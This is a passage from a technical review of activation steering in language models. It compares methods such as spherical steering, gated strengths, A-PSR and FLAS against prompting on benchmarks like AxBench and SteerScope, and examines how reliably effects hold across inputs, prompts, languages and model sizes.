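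Some methods change only part of a layer. Inference-time intervention (ITI), introduced in 2023, selects individual attention heads and moves their activations at right angles to the boundary of a linear classifier. AUSteer selects individual units and adapts the strength for each. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AUSteer on two Gemma 2 models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a large comparison of steering methods. AUSteer didn't make the intended concepts more common in either model, but one configuration is not enough to rule out editing single units.

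### Turning without lengthening

Addition lengthens a hidden state as well as turning it. Spherical steering, the method behind the perplexity figures above, only turns it:

h becomes r·(γv + √(1 − γ²)·n)

Here n has length 1 and points along the part of h perpendicular to v. Suppose h = (0, 10), v = (1, 0) and γ = 0.6. Spherical steering gives (6, 8), which still has length 10. Adding v at strength 7.5 gives (7.5, 10), which points the same way but has length 12.5.

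The argument for spherical steering is that the direction of a hidden state carries the concept and its length does not. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by training classifiers on hidden states from several models. For sentiment in film reviews, the classifiers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5% accurate with complete hidden states, 92.4% with hidden states rescaled to length 1, and 53.4% with the lengths alone. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so direction seems to carry these concepts.

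Keeping a hidden state's length fixed while turning it may not be best. At a similarity of 0.7, making the turned state 20% longer reduced perplexity from 152 to 84 times its normal value, with little change in the gain on the task. This was the best of the four lengths tested in all 70 comparisons. Ordinary addition, adjusted for each token to reach the same angle, also harmed perplexity and MMLU accuracy less than spherical steering did. At a similarity of 0.3, however, the extra length reduced perplexity only from 1.71 to 1.69 times its normal value. These results suggest that length matters, but it makes little practical difference at strengths that leave the model usable.

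Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strongly steering a hidden state while keeping its length fixed leaves less room for other information. Normalisation complicates this explanation, because most current transformers rescale the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward block, so the next block receives almost the same input whatever the length. The length still matters when the block's output is added to the hidden state. An output of length 5 at right angles to the hidden state turns it by 27° if the state has length 10, but by only 23° if it has length 12. A longer hidden state may therefore be more stable because the later layers' disrupted outputs change its direction less. One could test this by lengthening the hidden state in one experiment and shrinking those outputs in another.

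At high strengths, turning every token's hidden state by the same angle led to much higher perplexity than adding a fixed vector and then restoring the original length, although both methods preserve length. The first token of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Its hidden state is unusually long in Llama and Qwen models, so adding a fixed vector hardly changes its direction, while the fixed-angle method turns it as far as any other token.

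### Strength that depends on the input

A vector that reduces toxic language is unnecessary when the text is harmless, and adding it anyway can only do damage. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore multiply the strength by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. This gate, g(h), is the probability that a logistic regression at each layer gives for the unwanted behaviour. With addition, the edit is

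h becomes h + g(h)·a·v

The gate also works with other edits. If a = 10, a token with a gate value of 0.9 gets a strength of 9, and one with a value of 0.05 gets 0.5. To train the gate for toxicity, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for individual tokens.

They then compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. CAST, an earlier method, switches steering on or off instead of scaling it.

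| Toxicity of the generated text | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition with the gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The gate reduced toxicity in all three models and outperformed plain addition across the range of strengths. But it controls where the damage happens and doesn't remove it. In a test that steered Qwen away from bananas, the model with ordinary steering continued a story about an old man with two sons in programming jargon. With the gate, it wrote a normal story, even at twice the strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit and wrote "He lives in the file". With ITI in place of addition, it wrote about cheese.

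If the gate's classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the strength. For the banana test, the researchers therefore steered only at layers where the classifier was more than 75% accurate.

### Measuring the side effects

Steering one concept can change others that seem unrelated. Anthropic examined this in 2024 in *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a test of whether sparse autoencoder features could reduce social biases. Yang and colleagues cite it as early evidence that a model's concepts are entangled, so that changing one also affects others. Later benchmarks each covered only some of the possible side effects. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures:

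| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | How clearly the reply expresses the concept |
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Capabilities | Relevance to the user's request, following precise instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding |
| Safety and reliability | Compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, two kinds of social bias, truthfulness |
| When the effect holds | Change of language, amount of training data, choice of training data |

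GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rates the concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. In an earlier check on similar texts, its ratings matched people's ratings about as well as people's ratings matched each other's (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), though neither figure is high.

For the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues express each decline as a share of the measure's full range and average the results, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. This average can hide a serious failure on a single measure. Contrastive activation addition lowered Llama's result on school maths problems by 61 points, and a loss of that size would add less than 0.06 to the score.

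They tested 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Eight compute a direction or another edit from existing activations or autoencoder features, without training it to change the output. Nine train the edit itself or a classifier it relies on, and two use a separate network that produces an edit from a description of the concept. Of the other four, which don't edit activations, two retrain the model and two use prompts. The experiments used up to 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of training replies. In each pair, one reply expresses the concept and the other avoids it.

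For the main prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction to mention the concept even when it seems out of place. No activation method made the model express the concepts more strongly than this baseline did without having worse side effects on average. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, is trained to imitate the effect of such a prompt. It changes every layer, with a strength that depends on the activations. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12.

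Steering can still be useful despite this result, because A-PSR can express a concept more strongly than the prompt does. On 50 concepts tested in English, the prompt raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04, while A-PSR raised it by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20. The better choice depends on how much the user values the extra emphasis. To check whether the result depended on weighting the side effects equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In over 99.8% of them, no other method had both a stronger effect and milder side effects than the prompt. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, this held in 89% of weightings for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

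The comparison favors prompting because every concept comes with a written description that an instruction can repeat, and because both models have been trained to follow instructions. Steering might do better with a pattern that is hard to describe or in a model without such training. Prompting also can't help someone who wants to learn what an activation pattern does.

Methods that don't train their edits generally had worse trade-offs. In the English test on the larger model, adding a difference of means raised the concept score by 0.46, and a sparse autoencoder feature raised it by 0.20. Spherical steering raised it by only 0.03, so its success in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests doesn't carry over to every set of concepts and settings. With only a few training examples, a difference of means kept much of the effect it had with the full set, while A-PSR lost more. But A-PSR was still far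 more effective with 24 examples per concept.

Some side effects were beneficial. In the smaller model, some vectors slightly improved MMLU scores at low strength, and reversing them removed the improvement or lowered scores below the original. This supports the idea that the added concept interacts with what the test measures, because the reversed vectors should also have helped if any small disturbance could.

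### When the language changes

To test the effect of a change of language, Yang and colleagues kept the interventions and strengths they had chosen in English and gave the models matching requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The results for five methods in the smaller model, on the 0-to-2 scales, were:

| Method | Concept gain, English → others | Loss of relevance, English → others | Loss of fluency, English → others |
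|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

In other languages, most methods made the concept appear about as strongly as in English, but the replies were less relevant and less fluent. FLAS, one of the two methods that produce edits from descriptions (the other is HyperSteer), had less than half its English effect. Among the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, the edits reduced relevance more in the other languages for 11 and fluency more for 9. An evaluation that only counted how often the concept appeared would have missed most of the damage.

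One possible explanation is that a vector made from English replies partly represents the English language as well as the concept. It could then push a Korean reply towards English words, making it less fluent without hiding the concept. Counting the English words in the Korean replies would test this.

The damage was often milder in the larger model, where HyperSteer's loss of fluency in the other languages was 0.20, compared with 0.45 in the smaller model. But Yang and colleagues made all single-layer edits at layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the smaller model and 48% of the way up the larger one. The difference could come from the depth of the edit instead of the size of the model.

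## How reliably does the effect appear across inputs, tasks and languages?

A vector can work on some inputs and fail on others of the same kind. It can change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but have much less effect on the text it writes freely. It can also stop working when the prompt, the subject or the language changes. An average score on one set of test questions hides the failures on individual inputs and doesn't test for the other two problems.

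### Inputs of the same kind

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect varies between inputs. They tested contrastive activation addition, which uses the difference in mean activations between paired answers, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets contain 1,000 questions that a language model wrote about a single behaviour or opinion. For example, one question is whether the model would say it can pursue its goals better by working in secret, with "Yes" and "No" as answers (A) and (B).

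For each question, Tan and colleagues measure the logit difference:

m = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

They compute m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. For these seven strengths it works out as

s = Σ aₖmₖ / 7

where mₖ is the logit difference at strength aₖ. A steerability of 2 means that raising the strength by 1 raises the logit difference by about 2. A negative steerability means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

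Here are ten invented inputs. For simplicity, the effect is exactly proportional to the strength, so the steerability equals the change at strength 1.

| Input | Letter of the answer that shows the behaviour | m without steering | m at strength 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | B | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | B | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
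| 5 | B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | A | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 9 | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 10 | A | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The vector pushed the model the wrong way on four of the ten inputs, and on inputs 7 and 8 it reversed answers that already showed the behaviour. The overall figures still suggest that the vector works, because the average steerability is 0.8 and the model now chooses the behaviour on seven inputs instead of five.

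Tan and colleagues found the same thing in real models, where steerability varied widely within every set and was negative for some inputs. In several sets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Where the median effect was small, the effects often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, so few inputs had an effect near the median. A new search for the best layers on the worst sets found almost the same ones, so steering at the wrong layer doesn't explain the weak results.

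Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. In the invented data, steerability averages 2.4 when the answer showing the behaviour is B and −0.8 when it is A, as though the vector pushed towards the behaviour by 0.8 and towards the letter B by 1.6. Tan and colleagues found similar biases, towards A in some sets and B in others, and a general tendency to favour "Yes" over "No". These biases explained a large share of the variation in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

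The letter that went with the behaviour was already randomised across the training pairs, so any fixed difference between the activations for A and B should largely cancel in the average. Balancing the training data this way still doesn't remove the bias towards one letter, but an experimenter can at least detect it by testing each question with the answers in both orders.

### When the prompt changes

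Next, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. To measure how well the original vector transfers, they divided its steerability on the new prompts by the steerability of a vector made from those prompts. If the original vector has a steerability of 0.6 and the new one 0.8, the original keeps 75% of the achievable effect.

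The sets that were easiest to steer with ordinary prompts were usually also the easiest to steer with changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, which were smaller on average with changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. For several behaviours, the vectors transferred poorly.

A vector also tended to transfer less well the more the added sentence had changed the model's unsteered behaviour. The correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it matters because people often steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

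The transfer test is also relevant to whether a concept has the same direction throughout the space of hidden states. Tan and colleagues point out that even a curved relationship looks straight over a short enough distance. A vector that works on familiar prompts may therefore follow a direction that is correct only for hidden states close to the ones those prompts produce.

### What makes a vector unreliable

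In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, looking for properties of the training data that predict when steering has the opposite of its intended effect. At a fixed strength, the vectors pushed about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

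Changing the type of training prompt didn't make steering reliable. Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Vectors made from different prompt types for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

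One useful predictor was directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs of answers. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (3, 9) and (3, −9) have the same average, but a similarity of only 0.32 with it. In the second case, the steering vector leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in each pair, because those parts point in opposite directions and cancel out.

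The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. If we measure how far each hidden state extends along the vector, the discriminability index is

d′ = (average with the behaviour − average without it) / standard deviation

If both groups of hidden states follow bell curves with the same spread, and their means are 4 standard deviations apart (d′ = 4), 2% of the states fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, compared with 31% when d′ is 1. Sets with high agreement and good separation had larger effects and fewer reversals.

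An experimenter can calculate both numbers before steering, and they are more informative than the vector's stability. With 200 to 500 training examples, repeated samples gave almost identical vectors (cosine similarity above 0.99), but a precisely measured average can still be a poor summary of the individual differences, as with (3, 9) and (3, −9).

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues tested only one model and one steering method. They leave tests on other models and methods to future work, and name the more ambitious aim of predicting from a description of a behaviour how easy it will be to steer.

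*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that much of the variation would remain even with a better vector. It represents a concept by a central axis, a plane perpendicular to it and certain "sensitive sectors", and uses this geometry to explain why similar edits affect inputs differently. If this is right, averaging over more examples won't make steering reliable, and the edit has to depend on the input. The paper leaves the design of such edits to future work, so its practical value is untested.

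### From multiple choice to free writing

Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score, and relied on earlier evidence that the results generally agree with what models write. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian tested free writing in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025; Findings of EACL 2026). They asked 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families to summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts per setting. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity of the summaries, using vectors each made from 100 pairs of contrasting texts.

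Steering controlled the first three in every model and on all three kinds of text. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, had these average scores on news articles:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (the aim was to lower it) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
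| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as a prompt. The vector raised average sentiment by 0.28, but sentiment still varied widely between summaries, with a spread of 0.5. At strength 2, sentiment was much higher and more uniform, while reading difficulty rose again and varied more.

Toxicity barely changed below a steering strength of 2, probably because of the models' safety training. Above that strength, the text became incoherent, and much of the "toxic" output was repeated insults. How well a vector works therefore probably depends partly on what the model has learned to avoid.

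Strengths above 2 damaged the summaries in all the models. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. Invented facts were more common with sentiment vectors than with reading-difficulty vectors. No multiple-choice test could detect them, and a reader who hasn't seen the article may not notice them either.

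Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries and controlled larger models about as well as steering did. Combining the two worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt and a vector at strength 0.5 shifted average sentiment by about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. Adding a prompt can therefore avoid the strengths at which steering does the most damage.

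### AxBench

Four properties are too few to show how well a method works for concepts in general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts, such as errors in computer code, came from automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

For every concept, the training data consist of 144 replies to instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them so that they included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other half without being steered. The test then works as follows:

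1. Take ten everyday instructions that don't mention the concept.
2. Generate replies of up to 128 tokens at 14 different strengths.
3. Use five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept.
4. Score the replies to the other five at that strength.

GPT-4o-mini rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

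S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but ratings of 0, 2 and 2 give 0. An unsteered model that answers perfectly but never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, and so does a steered model that writes only about the concept and ignores the instruction.

Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept. They measured this by the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

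| Method | Steering, 2B model, layer 20 | Steering, 9B model, layer 20 | Steering, average | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to hidden states) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | not tested |
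| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear classifier | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting worked best, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, came closer to prompting and fine-tuning than any other steering method. It trains one vector to both detect the concept and steer the model.

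The difference of means averaged 0.239, which implies that most replies failed on at least one rating. If every successful reply scored 1.5, only 16% would have succeeded. This is much lower than the earlier examples suggest, even though the experimenters chose the best strength separately for each concept.

The linear classifier was nearly the best method at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering. Similarly, when Wu, Arora and colleagues used labels to choose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly.

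The difference of means beat the autoencoder on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, so the ranking between the two is less decisive than the average scores suggest. The figure in the paper's text is 61.6%, which doesn't match its table.

The benchmark puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage in two ways. First, if the automatic description of a feature is wrong, steering with that feature may produce what it represents and still get a low score. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Second, for the 2B model, they used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the model before it learned to follow instructions. Neither problem affects the difference of means, which still scored far below prompting.

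### Better features and trained edits

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. By using labelled data to select and describe features, they came close to LoRA's performance on the benchmark. In the original comparison, LoRA averaged 0.615, sparse autoencoders 0.165 and prompting 0.894, so the improvement is large but still leaves sparse autoencoders well below prompting. It also depends on labels, which sparse autoencoders otherwise don't need.

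Other methods compute a new edit for each input. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses gradients to adjust sparse features of the attention queries. Its targets were the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The method scored highest on five of the six levels, using the same scoring as AxBench. On "Evaluate" it scored 1.399, barely more than the 1.389 of a similar method without sparse features. On "Remember" every method scored below 0.51, because the model elaborates by default and had to stop doing so. The target therefore affected the scores far more than the choice between these two methods did.

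HyperSteer, which produces a vector from a written description, slightly outperformed prompting on concepts from its training data, scoring 0.742 and 1.091 in the two Gemma models compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On new concepts, it scored lower than prompting, with 0.608 and 0.934 compared with 0.762 and 1.091.

### Does a flow-based edit beat prompting?

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, claim that their method, FLAS, is the first trained steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, including on concepts that it hasn't seen in training. Instead of adding one vector, FLAS changes the hidden state in N small steps. At each step a trained network v looks at the current hidden state, the time t and the description c of the concept, and returns the next change:

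h becomes h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

T sets the overall strength. If v always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to T·v, which is ordinary steering at strength T. Because v's output can change after each step, the hidden state can follow a curved path, and different tokens can follow different paths. The main version uses three steps and T = 2 for every concept.

Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 16,000 concepts and tested it on 100 others:

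| Model | FLAS, new concepts | Prompt, new concepts | FLAS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.015 | 0.762 | 0.253 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.113 | 1.091 | 0.022 |

In the smaller model, the 95% confidence interval for FLAS runs from 0.968 to 1.060, well above the score for prompting. Jin and colleagues give no interval for the larger model. If it is about as wide, it extends roughly 0.05 on either side of the score, so a lead of 0.022 could easily be due to chance.

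Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompting and FLAS scores cover different concepts. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers. The list of new concepts used there was never public, so they drew their own 100 at random. Their statistical tests compare versions of FLAS with each other, not with prompting. Running the prompt on the same 100 concepts would take little effort and settle how the two methods compare.

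They also applied FLAS to Qwen3 4B, where it scored 0.960, and note that this is above the 0.762 scored by prompting Gemma 2 2B. Prompting worked much better in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, so it might also work better in Qwen3. This result shows that FLAS works in a second family of models, but it doesn't show whether FLAS beats prompting there.

The test concepts are new only in a narrow sense too, because they come from the same collection of Gemma feature descriptions as the training concepts. FLAS needed many training concepts to generalise, and overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 of them. The extra steps that let it follow a curved path account for part of its lead over prompting, and possibly most of it. A version with a single step scored 0.837 in the smaller model, still above prompting, so some of the lead comes from training on many concepts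 and adapting the edit to the input.

The evidence therefore supports the claim for the smaller model, but in the larger model FLAS and prompting are about equal. The score measures only three qualities of a reply, so it would miss other side effects, such as a loss of knowledge.

Steering can be useful alongside prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes edits designed to mimic the effect of a prompt. It also tests steering and prompting together, the combination that worked best for summaries.

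### Across languages

Studies of other languages test whether a vector can make the model write in a given language, or whether a behaviour vector made from English text still works in other languages. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested both together in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They combined nine target languages with 14 behaviours, such as being funny or serious, in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They made all the behaviour vectors from English text and added them at every layer, together with a vector for the target language.

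The scores below run from 0 to 100. Each is the harmonic mean of ratings for the language, the behaviour and, in most cases, the relevance of the reply, so a low rating on any of these lowers the score sharply.

| Method | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | All nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 73.3 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Vectors at constant strength | 70.6 | 60.2 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 49.6 |
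| Gates trained separately | 71.2 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 57.7 | 64.8 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 85.3 | 83.5 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

With constant strengths, the vectors did almost as well as a prompt in English but failed in most cases in Arabic and Russian. The gates keep the same vectors and change only their strengths. For a vector d at a given layer, the gate computes

h becomes h + (w·h + b)·d

where training sets w and b. Because the gated versions use the same directions, the low score for Arabic can't mean that an English behaviour vector is meaningless there. The fixed strengths were the main problem.

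Training the gates together helps because each vector changes the hidden states that the other gates respond to, and a gate trained alone is never exposed to those changes. Constant strengths also did far more damage to the model's knowledge. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 70.7% to 41.6% with two vectors at constant strength, but only to 63.9% with jointly trained gates.

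The comparison with prompting is not quite even, because the gates were trained on examples of each combination of language and behaviour, while the prompts involved no training. But Gurgurov and colleagues report that the gates also worked in six languages they weren't trained on, including Hindi and Czech. This makes it less likely that the gates were just fitted to each training language separately.

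A language vector can also succeed on paper while producing poor text. A program that identifies languages may accept a Spanish reply that is ungrammatical or has nothing to do with the prompt. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, therefore count a continuation as successful only if it passes three tests:

- A classifier identifies it as the target language.
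- Its meaning is closer to the correct ending of a short story than to an incorrect one.
- Its word sequences are not much more surprising than those of ordinary unsteered text in that language.

The test of meaning is lenient, because text unrelated to either ending would pass about half the time. Even so, results varied substantially across models and language pairs.

Michaelov and colleagues compared the difference of means with a method called LISECO, which makes the smallest change that satisfies a linear classifier for the target language. In simplified form, if w·h is below a threshold τ, the edit is

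h becomes h + [(τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²]·w

and otherwise it changes nothing. With w = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and τ = 8, the dot product is 3. The edit adds (0.6, 0.8), which brings it to exactly 8. In most of the eight models, LISECO did at least as well as the difference of means and needed much less tuning. The edit guarantees only that the classifier recognises the target language at the edited layer, though, and later layers may still produce something else.

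In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering improves the text models generate in languages with little training data. They steered four Gemma and Llama models as the models wrote examples for sentiment and topic classification in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. They used one kind of vector for the language and another for quality, which they computed by subtracting the activations for machine-translated text from those for human writing. They then trained a small classifier on the examples and tested it on human-written text.

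With a plain prompt, steering raised the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by an average of 1.7 to 4.6 points, depending on the model, layer and vector. The gains were smaller when the prompt already included examples in the target language. Results for individual languages varied much more. At an early layer, the language vector for Amharic raised the score by 8.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B.

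With a plain prompt, steering made the data worse in 23 of the 264 combinations of language, model, layer and vector. When the prompt included examples, that rose to 33 of 264. These figures are favourable because Cegin and colleagues used labelled data to choose the best of four steering strengths for each combination. Some of the small gains and losses are probably noise, since each classifier learned from only 20 or 50 examples per category.

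Strength settings were also hard to transfer from one model family to another. The Llama models often produced repetitive or empty text near the top of a range from 1 to 4, while the Gemma models remained stable at 100. Researchers may have no good way to find the right strength for a language with little labelled text.

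## Does the effect hold in larger models, and can a pattern be moved between models?

People who say that steering "scales" or "transfers" may mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence. The first is that a method that works in a small model also works in a larger one, with a new vector made from the larger model's activations. The second is that a vector from one model works unchanged in a copy of that model that has been fine-tuned (trained further). The third, and most ambitious, is that a vector works in a separately trained model once the experimenter has translated it into that model's activations.

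### What Wu and colleagues tested

Wu and colleagues found recurring patterns in many networks, but they report changing the activations in only two:

| Model | Found patterns | Inserted them | Removed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with 12 hidden units | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recurrent networks with 24 and 48 hidden units | Yes | No | No |
| T5-small | Yes | No | No |
| RWKV, 169 million parameters | Yes | No | No |
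| Mamba, 130 million parameters | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the networks with 24 and 48 units, the main evidence is a plot showing that the activity of five neurons from each follows the regularities in the training sequence. In T5, RWKV and Mamba, Wu and colleagues used the patterns only to detect words, which doesn't show that grafting would work in those models.

Comparing the two modified networks doesn't show how the effect depends on size, because they differ in more than size. One is a tiny recurrent network that predicts letters, and the other is a transformer with 8 billion parameters. A proper test would insert the activation patterns for the same words into several sizes of LLaMA and count how often each model writes about those words.

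### Recursive feature machines and 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested far more concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. They make their vectors with recursive feature machines, which learn from labelled hidden states without assuming a linear relationship between those states and the concept.

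The training data start from general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". The model reads half of them after an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the rest without it. The experimenter records a hidden state for each prompt and labels it 1 or 0. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit a function f that predicts the label of a hidden state from the labels of similar ones. Similarity falls as the distance √((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) grows. At first M is the identity matrix, so this is ordinary distance.
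2. At each training example, compute the gradient g of f, which records how much the prediction would change if each neuron changed slightly.
3. Replace M with the average of ggᵀ, the table that contains every entry of g multiplied by every other.
4. Repeat these steps a few times with the new M, so that neurons with more influence on the prediction count for more in the distance.
5. Take the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which the prediction changes most. Its opposite fits M equally well, so the labels have to decide which of the two points towards the concept.

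Suppose there are two neurons and two training examples, with gradients g = (2, 1) and g = (2, −1). The average of ggᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so in the next round a difference of 1 in the first neuron counts as √4 = 2, while the same difference in the second counts as 1. The top eigenvector is (1, 0).

A recursive feature machine multiplies gradients together, so opposite signs don't cancel. It can therefore find the earlier neuron that is 2 or −2 in texts about cheese and 0 in all others, though a difference of means misses it. But steering along that neuron can also move it away from a value associated with cheese. Adding 2 turns 0 into 2 as intended, but it also turns −2 into 0, the value in texts about other subjects.

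Beaglehole and colleagues compared three Llama models and found that newer and larger ones were more steerable, a result that UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* also reports. Their test used 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and "topophiles", people who love a particular place. Three models from one family allow only a few comparisons, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as age.

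The method also changes nearly every layer, which makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. If a vector of length 1 is added to the residual stream at strength 0.5 in each of 32 layers, the additions sum to a length of 16 if they all point the same way, and about 2.8 if they are all perpendicular. In an 80-layer model, the same setting could add up to 40. A fair comparison requires choosing the strength separately for each model.

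Beaglehole and colleagues also report that vectors learned from English text steer the model in other languages. However, *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), which used a different method, found that a trained vector worked better between languages the more similar their representations were. The English behaviour vectors that Gurgurov and colleagues tested also did poorly in Arabic and Russian until gates adjusted their strength.

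### The choice of token

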